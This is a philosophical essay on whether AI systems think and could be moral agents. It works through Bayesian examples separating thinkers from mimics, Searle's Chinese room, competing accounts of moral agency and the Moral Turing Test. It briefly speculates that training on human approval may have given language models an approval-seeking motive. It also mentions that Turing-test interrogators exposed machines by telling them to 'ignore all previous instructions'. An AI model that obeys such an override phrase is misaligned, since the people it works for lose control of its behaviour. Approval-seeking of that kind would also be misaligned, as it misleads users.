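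Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) drew a much bolder conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. (Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, lists the other two as David Danks and Leon Bergen, who is not the Bergen of the Turing test study.) They answered yes, arguing that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". They also complained about sceptics who revise their theories after each new success, always predicting that machines will fail at whatever they haven't yet done.

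A published reply objected that the comment treats humans and language models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. According to the reply, this comparison is uneven. We got the concept of intelligence from human intelligence, a natural phenomenon, and nobody fully understands what produces it, whereas engineers built language models and we know that they work by predicting text.

This reply infers too much about what a model does from what its training rewards. Knowing that training rewards good predictions doesn't tell engineers which procedures the model has learned for making them, and some of those procedures might amount to reasoning. As Moor told Stalker, a mechanical explanation doesn't exclude one in terms of thought. Still, the reply is right that the history of these machines matters. The complaint in *Nature* is fair when a sceptic keeps predicting failures that don't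 happen. But another sceptic could say that a machine trained on human text was always going to pass, whether or not it thinks, and further passes wouldn't count against that view.

### Why luck disappears and the mimic doesn't

The earlier worked example, in which ten passes raised the probability of thought to 99.8 per cent, compared a thinker only with a weak system that passes one test in three. Now suppose there is a third possibility, a mimic, which behaves like a human because somebody made or selected it to resemble humans. In this example, the mimic doesn't think but always passes.

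We start with a 1 per cent probability that the machine is a thinker, which always passes, 9 per cent that it is a mimic, and 90 per cent that it is the weak system. After each pass, we divide the weak system's probability by three, leave the other two unchanged, and rescale all three to add up to 100 per cent.

| Passes in a row | Thinker | Mimic | Weak system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
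| 1 | 2.5% | 22.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 67.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 86.8% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0.02% |

After ten passes, the judge can almost rule out the weak system and be confident that the machine didn't succeed by luck. But the probability that the machine thinks has reached only 10 per cent, and a million more passes wouldn't raise it further. The mimic is still nine times as probable as the thinker, as it was at the start, because both were certain to pass.

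The judge can learn much more from different questions. Suppose that after the ten passes the judge finds five questions that a thinker would handle every time and the mimic only half the time. If the machine passes all five, the mimic's share falls from 9 to 9/32, or about 0.28, against the thinker's 1. The probability that the machine thinks rises to 1/1.28, or about 78 per cent. Passing five more such questions would raise it to 99 per cent.

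Adaptive testing is therefore useful when it leads the judge to questions on which the rivals diverge, and wasteful when it produces more questions that both would pass. To find good ones, the judge needs some idea of how the mimic works. For example, a machine might solve well-known riddles by reproducing the well-known solutions. In one old riddle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. The judge could change the riddle so that the boat holds everything. A machine that recites the standard solution will take the goat over first and come back for the others, while anyone who has understood the question will put them all in the boat. (This works only until the programmers hear about it and train the machine on altered riddles. Then the mimic passes that one too, and the judge needs another.)

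Asking the machine to explain itself, as Turing's examiner did with the author of the sonnet, may not separate the rivals as well as it once seemed to. Rapaport describes how the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation. It replied that the passage was about Vera T. Sós, and that Vera is a woman's name. That is a good reason, but it may have played no part in the translation. A machine that has learned from millions of human explanations could produce a suitable one afterwards. People do this too. Some patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected confidently explain their own behaviour in ways that can't be right. A better method would be to change the facts, for instance by replacing Vera with a man's name, and see whether the translation changes as the explanation implies.

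A question that exposes a machine may not distinguish a machine that thinks from one that only mimics thinking. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or ordered the witness to ignore all previous instructions. A thinking machine might also respond to such an order in a way a human wouldn't. The interrogator could then identify the machine from its reply, but would learn very little about whether it thinks.

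### Searle's room

In 1980, John Searle described what looks like a case of passing without understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside send in notes in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, combines them with other shapes as the rules direct, and sends out the results. The rules are so good that his replies are as sensible as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of the notes mean. A computer running the same rules as a program would have nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

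The obvious reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the notes. The whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a brain may understand Chinese although none of its neurons do. Searle answered by imagining that he memorises the rule book and leaves the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

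This answer is less decisive than it looks. A defender of the system can say that by running the program in his head, Searle has produced a second mind, whose beliefs he doesn't share. If we ask him in English whether he understands Chinese, he will say no, but if we ask in Chinese, the answer will be yes, perhaps followed by an account of a childhood in Chengdu that Searle never had. If these answers came from two minds, we would expect the English-speaking one to know nothing about what the other understood. Searle's ignorance is therefore poor evidence that no mind there understands Chinese. The Chinese answer is equally poor evidence that one does.

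Searle's thought experiment shows that a person can carry out the steps of a program without understanding the conversation, but not that running the program never amounts to understanding. This seems to be the strongest reply to Searle, though it leaves open whether running a program ever does amount to understanding. Many people still find it incredible that somebody shuffling paper could produce a second mind, and Searle would say that symbols don't acquire meaning just because someone moves them around in the right order.

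Searle's objection matters to the cumulative argument because it doesn't depend on the results of any test. If the objection is sound, no program understands anything merely by running, however good its conversation. If it isn't sound, the Chinese room gives us no separate rival explanation to test for until somebody says what is in the rule book. A book that only listed replies would be a look-up machine, which is too big to build. If the book instead had rules for keeping track of what the notes were about, drawing inferences and correcting mistakes, following them would involve much of what we normally call thinking, and a sceptic would have to explain what was missing. Rapaport treats his own list of abilities as a list of what the rule book should contain.

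### Someone else's thinking

Block's chess cheat and Shieber's relay program also pass without the relevant ability, by copying their good moves and replies from somebody else. Thinking certainly produced those moves and replies, but it is a mistake to credit the cheat or the program with it.

More questions wouldn't reveal that a machine is relaying somebody else's messages, because a real thinker answers each of them. But experimenters can easily test for this by cutting the machine off from everyone except the judge. If it still replies sensibly, it isn't relaying messages. The judge could also ask about something that only a person in the room could know. Relaying is a practical problem in online experiments, where researchers can't see what the players are doing. A person who was supposed to be the human witness could paste in a chatbot's replies, and the judge would then be comparing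 two machines.

A sceptic might call a language model a slow relay, because it passes on the thoughts of the millions of people who wrote its training text. This is fair for some replies, such as a famous joke, where the wit belongs to whoever first made it. But a relay needs someone at the other end who is answering this particular question. When a judge asks the model to compare a remark from five minutes ago with a story the judge has just invented, nobody has ever written the answer, so the model has to put one together. Its material comes from other people, as most of anyone's vocabulary and ideas do. The dispute is about what the model does with that material, so the relay comparison raises the same question as the mimic.

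### The argument from mimicry

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober set out this worry in 2024. They were writing about consciousness, but their reasoning, which draws on an example from biology, can also apply to thought. A wasp's stripes are a good sign that it can sting. A hoverfly can't sting, but it has similar stripes because birds that have learned to avoid wasps also avoid it. Once we know this, we can't infer from a hoverfly's stripes that it can sting, although we can still make that inference about wasps.

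In the same way, fluent conversation is a good sign of an inner life in human beings. But if a machine converses fluently because its makers wanted it to resemble human beings, we can explain the resemblance without assuming an inner life, so we can't infer one from the conversation alone. Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that we would need some further reason to believe that a mimic has what it seems to have. They don't claim that it must lack it.

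A recent experiment shows a machine passing by mimicry. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system to impersonate one of their own group, using ten years of that person's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with the system and the real person at the same time. They identified the real person in 13 rounds out of 20, which is not significantly better than guessing. In a further comparison between the system and a human friend attempting the same impersonation, they preferred the system in 7 rounds out of 10. These numbers are small, and the rules helped the impersonators by limiting the conversation to set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof, and banning unrelated personal questions. But even if the system had won a thousand rounds, nobody would conclude that it was the person it imitated, because we know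 it succeeds by imitating the messages its designers gave it.

It may be harder, however, to fake thinking than to fake an identity. A hoverfly can look like a wasp without being able to sting. But a machine that imitates a grandmaster well enough to win, from positions no grandmaster has ever faced, can play chess, whatever its makers intended. Some imitations require the ability they imitate, and a long, varied conversation may be one of them. Segersven and Henttonen say that critics such as Searle and Block underestimate how much competence fluent interaction requires. This is plausible, but Segersven and Henttonen's evidence is that judges couldn't spot the machine, and judges who are looking for slang may not be testing much competence.

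*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) raises a related possibility about AI agents that play human roles. Further investigation might show that the mechanisms behind their mimicry do the same job as the neural mechanisms behind human behaviour. Such an agent would still have learned its behaviour by imitating us, but it would be misleading to say that it was *merely* imitating.

So a machine could be a mimic and also think. Training on human text explains why a model learned to talk like a person, but it doesn't settle what the model learned to do in order to talk that way. In the three-hypothesis calculation, we stipulated that the mimic doesn't think. With a real machine, some of the 9 per cent might belong to mimics that do think, and we would have to decide how much. If a third of the 9 per cent belonged to them, the probability that the machine thinks would level off at 40 per cent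 instead of 10.

The force of Schwitzgebel and Pober's mimicry argument depends on which property we attribute to the machine. A model can learn to write "my tooth hurts" from a few examples without having a toothache, so a mimic's report of pain is almost worthless as evidence. Finding the flaw in a new argument is not so easily learned without some capacity for finding flaws in arguments. Their argument is therefore much stronger against attributions of feeling, its original target, than against attributions of thought. It still has some force against attributions of thought, because a model may find shortcuts that work on nearly every question people think to ask.

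### Do we hold other people to the same standard?

Someone could object that this applies a double standard. I have never observed anyone else's thoughts. My evidence that my neighbours think is what they say and do, and if that is enough in their case, it should be enough for a machine that says and does the same. This is the parity argument, and Turing's remark about the "polite convention" is an early version of it.

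*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) defends a strict version, again about consciousness. It imagines a machine that no amount of interaction could distinguish from a human being, and considers ways to resist the conclusion that the machine is conscious. One is to say that real recognition comes from engaging with others rather than observing them, but the machine would, by definition, engage as well as a person does. Another is to suspend judgement. The paper argues that we should then suspend judgement about other people too, because our confidence that they are conscious also rests on behaviour and interaction. If we treat the two differently, we must be relying on something outside the interaction, which the paper calls a metaphysical commitment.

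Anyone who treats the machine differently must indeed be relying on something else, but it needn't be metaphysical. Suppose two students hand in identical perfect exam papers, and one of them had the answers beforehand. The teacher can reasonably give them different marks, because an ordinary fact about how the papers were written changes what they show.

We never rely on behaviour alone to tell whether other people think, because we also have plenty of ordinary facts of this kind about them. My neighbour has the same sort of brain as I do, descends from the same ancestors, and learned to talk in much the same way, as a child among people and things. I know that thinking helps produce my own sensible conversation, and the simplest explanation of my neighbour's is that it has the same kind of cause.

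I can apply the rule from the earlier calculation to both my neighbour and the machine and get different answers, because the background evidence differs. If I start with a one-in-a-million chance that my neighbour is an unthinking mimic, a sensible conversation leaves me almost certain that my neighbour thinks. If I start by regarding an unthinking mimic as nine times as likely as a thinker, as in the machine example, the same conversation can't raise my confidence that the machine thinks above 10 per cent.

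This answer can allow for children, who also learn to talk by imitating others and winning approval. A child has the same kind of brain as the adults they imitate, so the imitation gives us little reason to suspect that the child's behaviour has a different cause from theirs. We have more reason to suspect a different cause in a language model, which has learned from the same adults with very different machinery.

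Shared biology can't be our only reason for attributing thought, though. If visitors arrived from another planet, built spacecraft and argued with us about mathematics, we would presumably conclude that they think, even if they had nothing like a brain. Schwitzgebel and Pober agree, arguing that it would be an implausible stroke of luck if human beings had inner lives and every other species with equally sophisticated behaviour lacked one. Unlike language models, the visitors weren't made to resemble us, so mimicry doesn't explain what they do. A machine therefore needn't share our biology to deserve the same verdict. But because it lacks the visitors' independence from us, its defenders need other evidence, either from questions that an unthinking mimic would probably fail or from finding out how the machine produces its answers.

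## What does moral agency require, and how much of it shows in behaviour?

If further tests ruled out the unthinking mimic and everyone agreed that some machine thinks, whether it was a moral agent would depend on what moral agency requires besides thought. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, introduces the problem with an alien called TJ, who lands on Earth, speaks English and interacts with people. Scientists can't yet work out what goes on inside TJ, and a group of philosophers has to decide whether TJ is a moral agent. Even if TJ behaved impeccably, they would have to consider whether it would matter if TJ's brain were made of gummy worms or contained a crew of tiny humans in a control room.

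The philosophers on such a panel would probably disagree, because accounts of moral agency set very different conditions. An observer could check some of these conditions by watching TJ, but others concern things that watching could never reveal.

### Matchboxes and spam filters

The most permissive account is Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). It requires an agent to be interactive (it responds to its surroundings by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

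Whether something meets these conditions depends on what they call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer takes into account. When an owner, a mechanic and an insurer describe the same car, the owner may mention the anti-theft device, the mechanic that the engine isn't original, and the insurer that spare parts are expensive. All three descriptions are correct, but each leaves out features the others include.

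*Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a later chapter by Floridi, shows how much can depend on the level, using the example of Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to learn noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position Menace might face on its turn, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the right box and makes that move. If Menace loses the game, the operator removes a bead for each move it made. If Menace draws or wins, the operator adds beads of the same colours, so that it is more likely to repeat those moves. After enough games, Menace never loses.

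Someone who watches Menace play a single game will see it respond to its opponent but won't see it learn. If they watch a whole tournament, they will see it improve, and at this level it meets all three conditions and is an agent. If they can also look inside the boxes, they will find that a fixed rule for moving beads explains the improvement. At that level, Menace isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

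To be a moral agent on Floridi's account, an agent need only be capable of actions that cause moral good or evil. His chapter imagines a hospital camera recording two agents, H and W, one human and the other a machine. Both monitor a patient, take in new information and revise their procedures. In one version of events H kills the patient, and in the other W cures her. On this account, an observer who can't tell which agent is the human should accept that both are moral agents. Observers can also check whether an agent is good or evil by seeing whether its actions stay within an agreed limit. For a spam filter, the limit might be a maximum percentage of messages sorted wrongly.

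Conduct can therefore show almost everything this account requires, but only because the account requires so little. Floridi agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame such a machine. We can call it "accountable", but this means only that it caused the harm and that we may need to re-engineer it. Search-and-rescue dogs are moral agents in the same sense, although they treat the search as a game.

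Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that tornadoes also operate without human help, and that this has no bearing on whether they are agents. This is a good objection to treating such independence as a sign of moral agency, but it doesn't refute the whole account, since tornadoes don't learn. A spam filter does learn, so it is a harder case for the account. If it deletes a job offer, it has done harm, but it is difficult to believe that it has acted wrongly in its own right, as a person who deleted the message out of spite would have.

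Choosing the level of abstraction is also a problem. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) objects that a system may look like a moral agent to its users but not to its designer. If a table that the system can't modify controls everything it does, the designer can see this, and is fully responsible for its behaviour. Floridi and Sanders could reply that the designer is using a different level. Floridi does hold that some levels suit a given purpose better than others, though, and if the purpose is to decide whether a machine can act wrongly, the designer's knowledge seems highly relevant. Anyone who looks only at conduct has assumed that conduct is enough, which is what a behavioural test was supposed to help us find out.

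### Intending to act

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, also thinks that some levels are the wrong ones for this purpose, especially those that separate a machine from the people who design and use it. Johnson's own account starts from the traditional idea of an action. Suppose that a nurse deliberately switches off a life-support machine. On the traditional account, five things must be true for this to be an action that we can judge morally:

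1. The nurse has certain mental states, including beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The nurse's body moves.
3. The mental states cause the movement.
4. The movement has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

A computer could send a signal that switches off the same machine. Johnson accepts that the computer would meet the last four conditions, because something inside it caused the signal and the signal harmed somebody. (For a computer, the third condition requires only an internal cause, mental or not.) But the computer would fail the first condition. According to Johnson, its internal states are not mental states, and even if we described them as mental, they would not include an intention, because intentions arise from an agent's freedom.

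Johnson still thinks computers matter morally. Unlike a landslide, a computer does what it does partly because somebody designed it for a purpose. Johnson therefore thinks we should evaluate the designer, the computer and the user together instead of looking for a moral agent inside the machine.

The appeal to freedom is the weakest part of this argument. Johnson says that human beings act freely, while artefacts behave from necessity once people have put them to use. But if physical causes determine what our brains do, we also behave from necessity. Many philosophers, called compatibilists, think we can still be free and responsible if our actions have the right kind of cause, usually one that involves responding to reasons. A compatibilist would need to know what kind of process produced the computer's signal before denying that the computer acted freely.

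How much a test could reveal about a machine's intentions depends on what mental states are. Semler compares three theories of belief. Representationalists think a believer must have the right kind of internal representations. Functionalists think a belief is a state with the right causal connections to perception, behaviour and other mental states. Interpretationists think having beliefs is a matter of behaving in suitable patterns. If interpretationists are right, a long and varied test could display the patterns that constitute having a belief. On the other two theories, it would provide only evidence of what was happening inside the machine.

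None of these theories guarantees that current machines qualify. In the thesis that begins with TJ, Semler argues that AI systems at the start of 2025 had no mental states on either the interpretationist or the representationalist view, and so couldn't act intentionally.

### Ruth and Daniel

An agent that forms intentions may still not act for moral reasons. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each give up a Saturday to drive an elderly neighbour to hospital. Ruth goes because he is frightened and has no other way to get there. Daniel goes because people on the street will hear about it and think well of him. The neighbour gets the same help from both, but most of us would give Ruth more credit. Philosophers say she acted for the right reasons and Daniel didn't. Véliz draws a similar distinction between acting *from* ethics and acting merely in accordance with it.

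Daniel is still a moral agent. He could have acted out of concern when he drove the neighbour, and we can criticise him for caring more about his reputation. So when philosophers say that moral agents act for moral reasons, they mean that moral agents *can* do so, not that they always do. The worry about a machine is that it might do good deeds without this capacity.

Changing the circumstances may reveal a motive that a single good deed won't. If the neighbour asks to keep the trip secret, Ruth has as much reason to drive him as before, but Daniel no longer has any. If the neighbour's daughter offers to drive him instead, Ruth can happily stay at home, while Daniel may insist on going. A judge who could arrange both situations would learn a good deal about their motives.

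This method doesn't always work, because Daniel might drive the neighbour anyway, reasoning that secrets tend to get out. If he were careful enough about his reputation, he might do exactly what Ruth would do in every situation a judge could arrange. The judge would then have to rely on other evidence, such as an entry in Daniel's diary.

Language models make this problem more urgent because their developers trained them partly on human approval. That training may have given a model a desire for approval like Daniel's, something more like Ruth's concern, or a habit of producing considerate replies with no motive behind it. In most conversations, all three would look the same.

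### Responding to reasons and governing oneself

Semler breaks down responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. In one example, Aleks can take a short path home, which would mean injuring a bystander, or a longer path that would injure nobody. He needs to notice that the possible injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against taking the short path, and have enough control over his decision to act on that reason. A person can have one of these abilities without another. Somebody who has trouble reading faces may know that pain matters but fail to notice that another person is in pain.

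These abilities are fairly easy to test. Semler gives the example of someone who has to divide money between two people. If the decision responds to moral reasons, it should change when it turns out that one of them stole from the other. A judge could give a machine this problem, then a version that adds the theft and another that changes only the names. A machine that changed its answer in both cases, or in neither, would fail. If it changed its answer only when the theft was added, and did equally well on many unfamiliar problems, that would be good evidence that it could track moral considerations.

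Some philosophers think that a moral agent must be autonomous as well as responsive to moral reasons, and they mean more by "autonomous" than Floridi and Sanders do. Véliz considers eight senses of "autonomy" that Nomy Arpaly distinguished, and rejects most of them as tests of moral agency. Authenticity, for example, isn't necessary, since a person who distrusts her own convictions and copies other people may be less admirable but is still a moral agent. The relevant kind of autonomy is self-governance, which involves reflecting on one's values, endorsing them and acting on them.

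Responsiveness to moral reasons might not be enough for moral agency. Imagine a clerk who phones a wise friend before every decision and always follows the friend's advice. The clerk's decisions change whenever the moral reasons change, because the friend's advice does. But the friend does all the moral thinking. A machine would be like the clerk if it did the right thing in each situation only because its developers had specified what to do.

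Véliz thinks this is true of algorithms in general. They can't assess the goals people have given them. One of Véliz's examples is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States by looking for people who live in the poorest postal codes and have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software can't assess whether it should do this. Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, because the only way to change what it does is to reprogram it.

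That was a fair description of most software in 2021, but it fits language models less well. A user can give a chatbot an argument in ordinary words, and the chatbot may change its answer. It may also refuse to help with a scheme to exploit poor students. Parents and teachers shape what people refuse to do, much as developers train a chatbot to refuse, so a sceptic can't dismiss the refusal as an expression of the developers' values just because they trained the chatbot. Autonomy can't require values free of outside influence, or nobody would have it. It more plausibly requires that an agent can examine and revise the values it has. A judge could look for evidence of this by checking whether the machine ever objects to its instructions on grounds that nobody had suggested to it, but it would be hard to rule out earlier suggestions for a machine trained on so much human moral argument.

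### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz applies the idea to morality. A moral zombie might give money to charity or betray its friends, but it would feel no pleasure at saving a life or guilt at taking one. Véliz accepts that we can conceive of such a creature, but argues that we can't coherently conceive of it as a moral agent.

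Véliz argues that you can't understand what it means to inflict pain on someone unless you know from experience what pain is like. Nor can you value anything if you feel nothing. The "values" of an unfeeling machine would just be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights, and a machine that values nothing can't act for moral reasons. Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. Véliz says the person's difficulty is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason to help, because the robot has no desires and no idea how it feels to have aching arms. According to Semler, Kenneth Himma had reached a related conclusion in 2009, that deliberation and understanding require consciousness.

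If this is right, no behavioural test can be sufficient for moral agency, since a moral zombie would pass every test that a person would. But Véliz also predicts that no agent without feeling will ever be able to identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. If this is a prediction about what people can build, a machine that handled ethical problems well would be evidence either that it could feel or that the prediction was wrong. But if an "adequate" response means one that comes from felt understanding, the prediction is true by definition, and no behaviour could count against it.

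Semler defends the opposite view in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Semler agrees that moral agents need what philosophers call access consciousness, meaning that information is available to them for uses such as memory and reasoning, but denies that they need felt experience. The paper argues that a being without felt experience could have four capacities that moral agency requires: intentional action, the possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

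Beliefs don't need to feel like anything. Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country helps explain why she takes her passport to Zurich, but there is no particular feeling of believing it. The concept of pain is a harder case, because something that had never been in pain would be missing part of the concept. It could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for it to know its obligations. We already rely on this kind of knowledge when someone else is in pain.

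Semler borrows a list of the abilities involved in moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case. An examiner could test all of these abilities through conversation, and none of them obviously requires feeling.

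Véliz claims only that we must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are to understand a particular kind of pain, not that we must have felt that kind ourselves. Semler questions how such limited experience could give us that understanding. Having been sad doesn't teach a person what depression is like. And we can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what its suffering feels like. In both cases, what we know about the other person or animal seems to matter, rather than how closely our experiences resemble theirs.

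These examples weaken Véliz's argument but don't refute it. We object to hurting an octopus because we believe that being hurt feels bad to it, and we may understand what "feels bad" means only because some things have felt bad to us. Semler admits that the people in the examples are all conscious, and that nobody has ever encountered a being with moral understanding but no consciousness. Semler concludes only that Véliz and others still have to explain why moral understanding needs at least some feeling.

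Evidence about human beings doesn't settle the matter either. Psychopaths are often good at working out what other people feel but don't share those feelings, while some research suggests that autistic people show the opposite pattern. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola concluded that moral agency requires sharing other people's feelings. Semler suggests that psychopaths might instead be moral agents who behave badly, or might fall short of moral agency because they are poor at governing themselves rationally. Psychopaths also have plenty of feelings of their own, so they can't show us what a being without feelings would be like.

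Feeling may also matter because it motivates us. Véliz says that imagining the pleasure or pain we might cause moves us to act. Semler replies that an unfeeling agent could still desire that other people be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, because satisfying them would give it no pleasure. This reply depends on the earlier claim that something can have desires without feelings. Semler makes a good case for that claim with ordinary examples, such as wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard, but it is less obvious for things an agent wants for their own sake.

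### Whose promise is it?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models can't be morally responsible because they make no commitments of their own. If you deliberately deceive a friend, you have committed yourself to a course of action and can be asked to justify it, whereas hitting someone during an epileptic seizure involves no commitment and nothing to justify. According to Keshet, making a commitment requires being able to regard your actions as yours and having thoughts that mean something to you, not only to people who interpret what you say.

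Keshet explains this second requirement with a thermometer. Its reading of 22 °C is about the temperature only because we use it to find out the temperature, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. Someone who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard, however, is mistaken. Keshet thinks a language model is like the thermometer, because it has learned how words relate to one another but has no access to what they mean. Some models also process images or sound, but in Keshet's view they still rely mostly on text.

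The paper's title refers to chance in a model's replies. The program usually picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities the model has calculated, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet says this randomness isn't choice, which is surely right. A person who tosses a coin to decide whether to keep a promise isn't acting more freely than one who thinks about it.

But this doesn't show that a model never chooses. Its operators can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, and nobody would think this affected whether the model was a moral agent. If a model does weigh reasons, it does so in the calculations that produce the probabilities. Keshet argues that those calculations capture only statistical patterns because the model learned them by predicting text. Keshet infers too much from what training rewards, as does the published reply to the comment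 in *Nature*. Keshet also says that training doesn't involve sampling from the model. This is true of the first stage, but not of the later training on human approval.

Keshet is more persuasive about promises. A model may say that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking one in a different conversation, without treating either statement as binding. A judge could test this by showing the model both statements. We would expect something with commitments to notice the conflict, explain or withdraw one statement, stick to what remained even when that was inconvenient, and admit when it had broken its word. A chatbot that keeps no record of its conversations can't do much of this, even if its promises seem sincere.

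Yet Keshet probably wouldn't change his mind if a machine did all these things. He says that producing the same outputs as a committed agent doesn't show that the outputs mean anything to the machine, or that it owns them as commitments. This makes his position hard to refute, but it also makes it hard to know when even a person has met the requirement, because we normally judge whether people have committed themselves by whether they keep their word and answer for it when they don't.

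### What a judge could find out

The table lists six conditions from these accounts and the conduct that would be evidence for each. Some conditions, especially control, mean different things in different accounts.

| Condition | Conduct that would be evidence | What conduct could never show | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to moral considerations | Picking out what matters in unfamiliar situations without a hint | That these things matter to the machine | Semler, Véliz |
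| Control | Changing a decision when the reasons change, but not when only the wording does | That the machine is free in a sense that goes beyond responding to reasons | Semler, Johnson, Keshet; Floridi and Sanders in a weak form |
| Acting for reasons | Doing the same good deed when nobody will know or approve | The motive of an agent whose wish for approval would always lead to the same conduct | Semler, Véliz, Johnson, Keshet |
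| Understanding | Explaining why an act is wrong and applying the explanation to new cases | That the machine knows what suffering feels like | Semler; Véliz, who thinks it needs feeling |
| Consciousness | Perhaps describing experiences that it couldn't have learned to describe from people | That the machine feels anything | Véliz, Himma |
| Ownership of commitments | Keeping promises at some cost, and answering for broken ones | That the commitments mean something to the machine itself | Keshet |

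Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones, because they can help to rule out a machine even on accounts that don't allow tests to establish that it is a moral agent. A machine that consistently ignored the theft when dividing the money would fail Semler's conditions, and Véliz and Keshet would have no reason to count it as a moral agent either.

How much good test results could show depends on which account of moral agency is correct. If Floridi and Sanders are right, many spam filters already qualify as moral agents, so a judge could decide quickly. If Semler is right, a long and well-designed series of tests could provide strong evidence, as long as the judge could also rule out a machine that had only learned what moral agents tend to say. If Véliz is right, a machine would also need to feel something, even if we were certain that it had all of Semler's other capacities. If Keshet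 is right, we would need to know that the machine's commitments meant something to it, which he doesn't think any pattern of outputs can show.

A judge who isn't sure which account is correct has to allow for both. Suppose the judge thinks Semler's account and Véliz's are equally likely to be right, gives the machine a 10 per cent chance of having feelings, and is certain from the tests that it has everything Semler requires. The probability that the machine is a moral agent is then 55 per cent, which is the 50 per cent chance that Semler is right plus the 5 per cent chance (half of 10) that Véliz is right and the machine has feelings. More tests of the same kind wouldn't raise this figure, because the judge is already certain of everything they could show. To raise it, the judge would need better evidence that the machine feels something, or a better argument that a moral agent doesn't have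 to.

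## What is the Moral Turing Test, and does it survive its critics?

Philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires, and they also disagree about which actions are right. Turing had met a similar difficulty with the word "thinking" and got round it by proposing a game. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested getting round the moral disagreements in the same way. They were writing for people who might one day build an artificial moral agent and would need some way to tell whether they had succeeded. They began with a Moral Turing Test based on conversation, replaced it with one based on actions, and ended with one in which judges compare how well two agents behaved. (Robert Sparrow's Turing Triage Test has a similar name but concerns moral patients, since it is about when we might reasonably save a machine instead of a human life.)

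### The overcharged tenant

Suppose a human clerk keeps the accounts in one office of a letting agency, and a machine keeps them in another. Each discovers that the agency overcharged a former tenant by £200 three years ago. Neither tenant noticed, and nobody else will find out unless the clerk or the machine reports the mistake.

In the conversation version of the test, an interrogator questions the human and the machine by text, as in Turing's game, but only about morality. The interrogator might describe the overcharge and ask what a clerk ought to do, then ask whether it would matter if the tenant were rich or the agency were close to bankruptcy. If interrogators can't identify the machine more often than they would by guessing, the machine is, "on this criterion, a moral agent". This version avoids disputes about ethical standards because the interrogator only has to decide which answers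 came from the machine, not which are morally correct.

But someone can explain very well why the tenant should have the money back, and then keep it. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed a version of the test based on actions, in which the interrogator reads descriptions of what the human and the machine did, without details that would give away which is which. Suppose one description says that the clerk found the overcharge late on a Friday, left it until Monday, forgot about it, and repaid the £200 a fortnight later. The other says that the clerk repaid the money the same afternoon with three years' interest, then checked all the other accounts from that month and found eleven more tenants the agency had overcharged.

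The interrogator guesses that the second clerk is the machine, because few people would start on a month's accounts at five o'clock on a Friday. The guess is correct, and if interrogators keep guessing correctly in cases like this, the machine fails the test only because it behaves better than the human. Allen, Varner and Zinser foresaw this problem and concluded that it was a mistake to require the machine to be indistinguishable from a person. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues may have found a similar effect in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). People in their experiment could tell a computer's moral evaluations from human ones, possibly because the computer's seemed better.

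In the comparative version, the interrogator reads the same two descriptions but is asked whether one agent acted less morally than the other. Most people would choose the clerk who forgot. The machine passes as long as it isn't judged the less moral of the two, so it can pass even if its better behaviour reveals that it is the machine.

### What the comparative version gives up

The comparative version solves that problem, but it brings back the moral disagreements that the test was supposed to avoid. An interrogator can spot the machine without any view about right and wrong, but needs one to say which agent acted less morally.

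Whether a robot passes a Moral Turing Test can depend on who is judging. *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test* (Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, 2015) discusses an example from the film *I, Robot*. After a car accident in a river, Detective Spooner tries to save a twelve-year-old girl from drowning, but a robot saves him instead because it calculates that he is more likely to survive. Spooner never forgives robots for this, and he is sure that a human would have gone for the girl. A judge who agrees with him would rate the robot as less moral than a human rescuer who tried to save her. A judge who thinks that rescuers should save whoever they are most likely to save would reach the opposite verdict.

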